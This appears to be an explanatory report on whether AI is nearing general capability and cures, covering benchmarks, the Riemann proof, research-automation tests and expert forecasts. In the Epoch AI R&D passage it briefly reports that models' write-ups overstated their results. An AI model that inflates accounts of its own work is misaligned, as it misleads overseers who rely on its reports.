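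Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The difference comes mainly from memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other set-up also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long histories so that it can keep using them. With this extra memory, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting, including "none", compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent without it.

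The higher score is the better comparison with people, because the human players did not lose their memories between moves. In the set-up that produced it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The improvement is remarkably fast on either score, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

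ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player who makes the right moves always wins. A biologist looking for the cause of Alzheimer's has none of these advantages.

### A benchmark for scientific work

Terminal-Bench Science is closer to researchers' everyday work. It extends the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench by giving an agent a computer's command line and a scientific computing task. Automated tests then check the result. Astra passed 64.6 per cent, against 52.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.4 per cent for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

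OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these scores, along with others that improved much less.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

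The new model nearly tripled one score and barely changed another. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a ten-point gain on one is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on another, and Terminal-Bench Science is still at version 0.1. But the bottom three rows, the ones closest to medicine, would surprise anyone who expected a more intelligent model to improve evenly across the sciences.

### Judging AI by what it achieves

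Some researchers would judge AI by its results instead of benchmarks. Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, has proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build an AI scientist by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, largely on its own. The challenge also tests whether the system could pass for a leading human scientist. Nobody can train a model on the answers, because nobody knows them yet. But a prize often comes decades after the work. The prize for AlphaFold came quickly, but it went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper, who had chosen the problem and built the system.

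Hassabis has suggested a test that would not take decades. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before relativity, then see whether it could derive the theory as Einstein did. As in the Stanford "virtual biotech" experiment, the cut-off date is meant to distinguish discovery from recall.

The test would be hard to run. Current models learn from trillions of words, far more than survive from before 1905. The examiners would also have to decide how much to say in the question, since telling the model which experiment to focus on would give it part of what Einstein had to work out himself.

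Marking the answer would be harder still. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide it, while Einstein dropped it and started from two principles. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that both theories fitted the known data about equally well at first, and that Einstein's only later proved far more fruitful. An examiner in 1905 who marked answers by their accuracy could not have told the two apart. Examiners today could do so only because they know what happened later, so the test works only for discoveries that people have already made.

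AI has not yet cured a disease. Counting cures is the simplest test, but drugs take so long to develop that even the 2030 count will mostly reflect what AI could do in the early 2020s.

### What a breakthrough would show

AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for about 50 years, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. DeepMind's plasma controller and weather models are just as narrow. An energy breakthrough could tell us even less about general capability, because AI may have contributed little to it. If the SPARC tokamak produces more fusion energy than is used to heat its plasma, that will be mostly because of its magnets.

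Bayes' rule shows how much a breakthrough ought to change someone's mind:

new odds of AGI = old odds × (chance of the breakthrough if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI-made cure in some period is 30 per cent if AGI is near and 15 per cent if it is not. A cure would then double the odds that AGI is near, so someone who put that chance at 50 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent. If no cure appeared, the odds would be multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.85, and the same person should lower their estimate to about 45 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence, and a cure made by a specialised model would be weaker evidence still, because its chances in the two cases would be closer together.

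The lack of a cure is weak evidence that AI is far from general capability, because general intelligence is not enough to produce one. Thousands of capable scientists have worked on Alzheimer's without finding a cure. But AI companies are promising millions of tireless copies of very good scientists. If such a workforce existed and still had nothing promising in human trials after ten years, that would count heavily against the promise, though the difficulty of biology might explain the failure better than any shortcoming of the AI.

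Several unrelated successes are much stronger evidence than one. If each independently doubles the odds that AI is close to general capability, five multiply those odds by 32, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 97 per cent. Binders for 14 proteins are closer to one success than to 14, because the same method produced them all.

To show general capability, the results also have to come from one system. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, appeared within days of the claims about Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that a stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The generality must also come from the system rather than the person using it. An expert who picks a promising question, rejects the bad answers and recognises the good one has done much of the hard part of research.

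General-purpose models already have a fairly varied record by this standard. GPT-6 models have tightened results about prime numbers, found exact formulas for fusion plasmas and designed proteins that seem to bind. Claude has produced results on an unusual enzyme system and the Riemann hypothesis. This variety is better evidence of generality than a single cure would be. But different versions of the models produced different results, experts chose nearly all the questions, and companies seldom publish the problems their models failed to solve.

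### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a somewhat famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September and a month later released 706 significant results at once, a release mathematicians call "The Drop".

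On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, posed in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

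International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, after which Claude made technical advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. So an expert was involved, but he was not doing the hard part himself.

This was a far greater intellectual achievement than most drugs require. Whether it brings AI much closer to curing anything depends on whether intelligence is a few general ways of learning or a large collection of particular skills, each of which developers have to train. If it is a few general ways of learning, a system that becomes superb at mathematics should soon become good at everything else. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, who says he has been hearing this question since 1984, bets that it is a large collection of skills.

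So far the evidence mostly supports him. In November the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest available to the public, tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mollick was more impressed by Claude Fable 5.2 after trying it on jobs from hacking a keyboard to planning a business, and called it "almost" AGI. But he found lapses of taste and judgement that the model did not identify until he complained.

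### Easy to check, hard to check

Mathematics suits AI because computers can check formal proofs easily and reliably. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof on each attempt, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 500 attempts to find the five or so correct proofs. Developers can also use a reliable checker in training, by rewarding the model automatically whenever it succeeds.

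Generating many proofs and checking them works much less well when the checker is unreliable. If one proof in 100 is right, and the checker passes every right proof and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. If it passes 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about ten in eleven will be. Medicine has the same problem, because its cheap checks are tests in cells and mice, and most drugs that pass them then fail in people.

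Many research questions have no checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and an author may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Still, the grading was more careful than what most AI-written papers get from overworked reviewers.

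*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different kind of test, which Epoch AI ran in October. Agents had to invent a method of training language models that worked as well as one people had recently published, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

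Epoch's result suggests that the time and money a check takes matter as well as its reliability. The task had a clear score, so an agent could see whether its new method worked. But each check meant training a model, so the agent could not try thousands of ideas as it might with a proof. This is a bad sign for drug discovery, where the decisive check is a trial that costs millions of dollars and takes years.

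AI agents are quickly getting better at short research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These tasks are mostly parts of a project that somebody else has designed, such as monitoring a training run, which agents managed 79 per cent of the time.

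AI is further behind at choosing questions worth answering. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions and wrote five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Mollick got a better result from Fable 5.2, which chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, but found no comparable rise in later signs of business activity. He thought the paper was close to a real contribution and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, though it was 182 pages long and no person had fully checked it.

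### Predicting within a framework, or replacing it

Some critics argue that current AI makes ever better predictions within an accepted framework but can't replace the framework, as the greatest advances do. Google DeepMind has also published doubts about whether today's models can make major scientific leaps, as Atlantico's *Pour Google Deepmind, l'IA ne possède pas encore ce qu'il faut* (2026) reported in July.

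Asimov Press illustrates the argument with cholera. In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors blamed disease on bad air. William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they were highest in low-lying districts, where he thought foul vapours collected. Deaths were actually higher there because those districts were nearer the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak better than he did without suggesting that the water was dangerous, because his records were organised around air.

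This is a strong objection to specialised models, which learn from data that people have already sorted into categories, but a weaker one to general-purpose models. If a language model had been trained on everything Londoners wrote at the time, its training data would have included the work of John Snow, who was arguing by 1849 that water carried the disease. An agent could then have requested figures for deaths by water company, as Snow later did. It would have been harder for the model to favour Snow's explanation when most doctors did not, because a model that learns mainly to predict what people write may lean towards the majority view.

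There is also some evidence that models can invent their own vocabulary. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra devised a compact notation for objects, rules and plans that nobody had taught it for those games. This is a small-scale version of replacing a messy description with a simpler one, though the games have only a few fixed rules.

The Riemann proof may turn out to be a better test. Many mathematicians had assumed that a proof would need new theory, or new concepts that explain why a result is true. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version used many ideas people had already toyed with. Claude's proof, he said, seemed to have "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell whether the proof contained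 new theory or applied an enormous amount of existing technique. Finding out could take years, because people have to understand the proof first.

Even if the critics are right that AI cannot replace a scientific framework, that limit matters more for AGI than for cures. Few human scientists ever replace one, so an AI that could not might still match nearly all of them. Many great medical advances did not need a new framework either. Edward Jenner introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796, more than half a century before germ theory.

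## What do forecasters expect, and how good have they been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but most rightly expected it to have little effect on the economy so far. In medicine, they expect gains to take decades. Even when asked to assume very rapid AI progress, experts on one large panel forecast that American life expectancy would rise only slightly faster than it has since 1946.

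### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made since early 2025, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

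| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
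| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Experts in an earlier tournament also underestimated AI. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, they expected in 2022 that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and it did so in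 2025.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he didn't take compounding seriously enough. If progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2 to 32 per cent in two years, and more than half of the rise comes in the last six months.

Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, close to the result of 40.7. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62 per cent and the result was 82.

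Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

### Does the lesson carry over to cures?

Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, how much people use it and what they pay for it, but none about deaths, emissions or energy prices. The closest were forecasts about the economy, where he and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on output or jobs by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania also distinguishes AI's progress from its effects. He says that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling".

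So the lesson applies only in part. An AI model's score on a mathematics test can improve within months, but most drugs that could win approval by 2030 are already in trials. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI therefore expects AI to first speed up research done at a desk, including software, mathematics and some early-stage biology. Someone who doubled their estimate of AI's mathematical ability in 2025 would have had little reason to change their forecast of drug approvals for 2028.

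Forecasters could still be underestimating AI's later effects. If AI turns out to be much better at choosing drug targets than they expect, the first sign would be a higher success rate in Phase II trials around 2030, and the extra approvals would follow in the mid-2030s.

Amodei has promised that several major diseases will be relics in "less than a decade". Multiplying ten years by the factor of one to three in Todd's rule for company leaders gives a date between 2036 and 2056. But the rule comes from promises about software, and promises that depend on clinical trials could slip by much more.

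### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 members are mostly computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

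In August and September 2025 the panel answered one question about medicine and another about energy. The first asked how much of the revenue from recently approved American drugs (those approved in the same year or the year before) would come from drugs that AI had discovered, or from products based on them. The second asked what share of American electricity would go to training and running AI systems, which was about 1 per cent in 2024. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), with the range of the middle half of experts in brackets.

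| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales | 1.6% | 5% (2–10%) | 25% (10–50%) |
| AI's share of US electricity | 4% (3–6%) | 7% (5–10%) | 12% (8–20%) |

Superforecasters gave slightly lower figures than the experts for electricity but were far more optimistic about drugs in 2040, with a median of 45 per cent. The public's median was 15 per cent.

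The drug forecast is less informative about medical progress than it looks. Many of the optimists argued that every drugmaker will use AI as a standard tool by 2040, in which case nearly every new drug might count as AI-discovered. If American regulators kept approving about 50 new drugs a year and all of them counted, the share would be 100 per cent, but patients might be no better off.

In the short run, the answer also depends heavily on which drugs count as discovered with AI. Murphy and colleagues say the question covers drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. That would exclude zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Nimbus identified in 2020, and rentosertib, whose molecule dates from 2021. But many panellists took a broader view. The question's background notes imply that all the drugs approved in 2026 and 2027 would have very roughly $35 billion in sales in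 2027, so 1.6 per cent is about $560 million. Zasocitinib could reach that figure almost alone if it counted and sold well, but the true answer might be close to zero if it didn't count.

How much electricity AI uses is easier to settle, because servers can be counted and power is metered. But that figure leaves out any energy AI saves, so it isn't enough to determine whether AI will help the climate.

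### Health and growth if AI progress is rapid

In June and July 2026 the panel forecast final outcomes under different assumptions about how far AI will have advanced by 2030. When the panel first used these scenarios, in 2025, the rapid one included AI researchers that produce "bespoke cancer cures" and materials that revolutionise energy storage. In the moderate one, laboratories made rapid but not revolutionary improvements to solar cells and fusion components.

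The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median answers:

| Outcome | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
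| Yearly growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | Not given | 5% |

Deaths from the three infectious diseases would fall by about 5.8 per cent a year in the rapid scenario and 1.5 per cent in the slow one. That nearly fourfold difference would be transformative, but many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of it, because they blamed most of these deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Some thought AI could help by making poor countries richer.

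The life expectancy forecast is much less dramatic. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years to 2023. Under the rapid scenario, experts expect it to rise by 16 years over the next 77, only about 1.2 times as fast. Part of the reason may be that few Americans now die young, so further gains have to come from treating diseases of old age. The experts forecast this incremental gain even though they had been told to assume very powerful AI by 2030.

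These forecasts deserve less trust than forecasts for next year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But these forecasts extend to 2100, more than 70 years from now. Only one of the scenarios can happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the others.

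AI may eventually help with such questions. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, for the first time. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### Patel, Erdil and the panel

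People who follow AI closely disagree by decades about when it will match human experts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

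The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer timeline. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel and Erdil are forecasting different things. Patel's forecast is about expertise, and it assumes that the progress in mathematics will spread to AI research, where experiments run on computers, and then to fields such as biology, where they don't. It does not require faster clinical trials. Erdil's date is for full automation, which taken literally includes the work of nurses, builders and laboratory technicians, so it depends on robots as well as on reasoning. Erdil also argued in a 2025 essay with Matthew Barnett that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, not from research.

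For patients, the gap between the two may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose Patel is right and an AI that matches the best biologists puts a new drug into Phase I at the end of 2030. Drugs take an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval, so this one would reach the market in 2041, or in 2036 if trials took half as long.

The panel is more cautious than either of them. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all.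 Together, these forecasts imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The survey closed before the breakthroughs in mathematics that changed Patel's mind, so forecasts in the next one may be earlier.

### Older promises and their dates

In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use IBM's Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in its campaign to end cancer. Watson was supposed to read patients' records and the medical literature and recommend treatments. By early 2017 the hospital had put the project on hold after spending $62 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas System, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. The technology was far weaker than today's models, so its failure is poor evidence of what they can do. The announcement gave no date for ending cancer, so nobody could check whether the campaign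 was on schedule.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Around a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the United States, yet the number of radiologists is still projected to grow, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hinton says he failed to foresee that cheaper scans would lead hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He was also too early about the technology.

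AI drug companies made bold claims too. In January 2020 Andrew Hopkins, who then ran Exscientia, told the BBC that AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade. Only five AI-enabled drugs were in Phase III by March 2026, so his prediction will not come true if "create" means "bring to market", though it might if it means "help to design". Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that more than $18 billion had gone into over 200 biotech companies that promised to speed up development with AI. Recursion, which had merged with Exscientia, shelved three drugs in May 2025 to cut costs.

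In January 2025 Hassabis hoped Isomorphic Labs would have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year. It missed that date and seems likely to miss the next one, the end of 2026, and Hassabis has since stopped giving a date. Such delays are common in drug development and don't show that the drugs are bad. But a promised cure is even more likely to be late, because the company controls when it applies to start a trial, while a cure also depends on how patients respond.

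### Betting on an AI drug

People who write prediction market questions have to define their terms. On Manifold, where users bet play money, the price of a "yes" share is roughly the traders' estimate of the probability. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* counted a drug only if software did a significant part of the design. Traders once put the chance at 30 per cent and later at 9, and no qualifying drug was approved in time.

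Another Manifold market, *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass*, covered Phase I trials through the end of 2025. It settled as "yes" because of GB-0895, the asthma antibody. The reasons included a registered Phase III trial and the company's "extremely confident" press release. A drug that starts Phase III has normally passed Phase I, so it is reasonable to conclude that GB-0895 did. It is harder for outsiders to check how much of the design was due to AI.

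Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, which covers approvals up to the end of 2030, has the strictest rules. AI must have designed the molecule; finding the target is not enough. This rule is clear, but it excludes much of what matters for cures, such as a drug that chemists design by hand after AI discovers the cause of Alzheimer's.

At the other extreme, Manifold listed a market on whether the FDA would approve an "AI developed cure" for a previously incurable major illness before 2030. Traders at one point put the probability at 53 per cent. The title alone doesn't specify how much of the work AI must do or which illnesses count as major, and "cure" could mean anything from a long remission to no trace of disease.

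### How to word a forecast

People can settle a forecast only if it specifies a product or a rule for which products count, a regulator, the size of the effect, a date and a source for the answer. The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows why the source matters. It relies on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. If the institute reports nothing before the end of 2027, the answer for that year will be "no", although AI has already solved Navier–Stokes.

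Precise questions can also be trivial. Good Judgment Open (2026) asked about first regulatory filings for new drugs by Absci, Insilico, Isomorphic and Recursion, and specified which type of filing counts in each country. Anyone can check the answer in company announcements, but a filing is only a request to begin testing in people.

"AI will cure cancer" fails every one of these tests. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, so a usable version has to choose one:

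> By December 31, 2036, the FDA will approve a drug for pancreatic cancer that has spread, for which software proposed both the target and the molecule, according to a paper or patent from before the first human trial. In a randomised trial, at least half of the patients who took it will be alive with no detectable cancer five years after starting treatment.

Only about 3 per cent of Americans whose pancreatic cancer has spread when doctors find it now survive for five years, so this would be an extraordinary advance. The deadline is also much tighter than it looks. Approval comes an average of 1.3 years after Phase III, so the five-year results would have to be ready by about September 2035 and patients would have to start treatment by September 2030. Phases I and II take almost six years on average, so at normal speed the drug would have had to enter human trials in late 2024. Dropping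 the five-year condition would make the deadline easier to meet, but a drug that shrank tumours for a few months could then count.

The promise that cancer will be a relic needs a different version, because it is about everyone's risk of dying:

> The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States in 2036, as published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, will be at most a tenth of the rate in 2026.

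That would require the rate to fall by about 21 per cent a year. A fall of 1.5 per cent a year would leave it only 14 per cent lower by 2036. This version leaves out AI because it would be very hard to prove what caused the fall, but if the fall were that large, it would matter much less who or what deserved the credit.

The last ingredient is a probability, which lets people score a forecast afterwards. For yes-or-no questions the panel uses the Brier score:

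score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A trader who gave a 30 per cent chance of an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025 scored 0.09, and one who gave 9 per cent scored about 0.008. Someone who is certain that cancer will be a relic by 2036 will score either 0 or 1.
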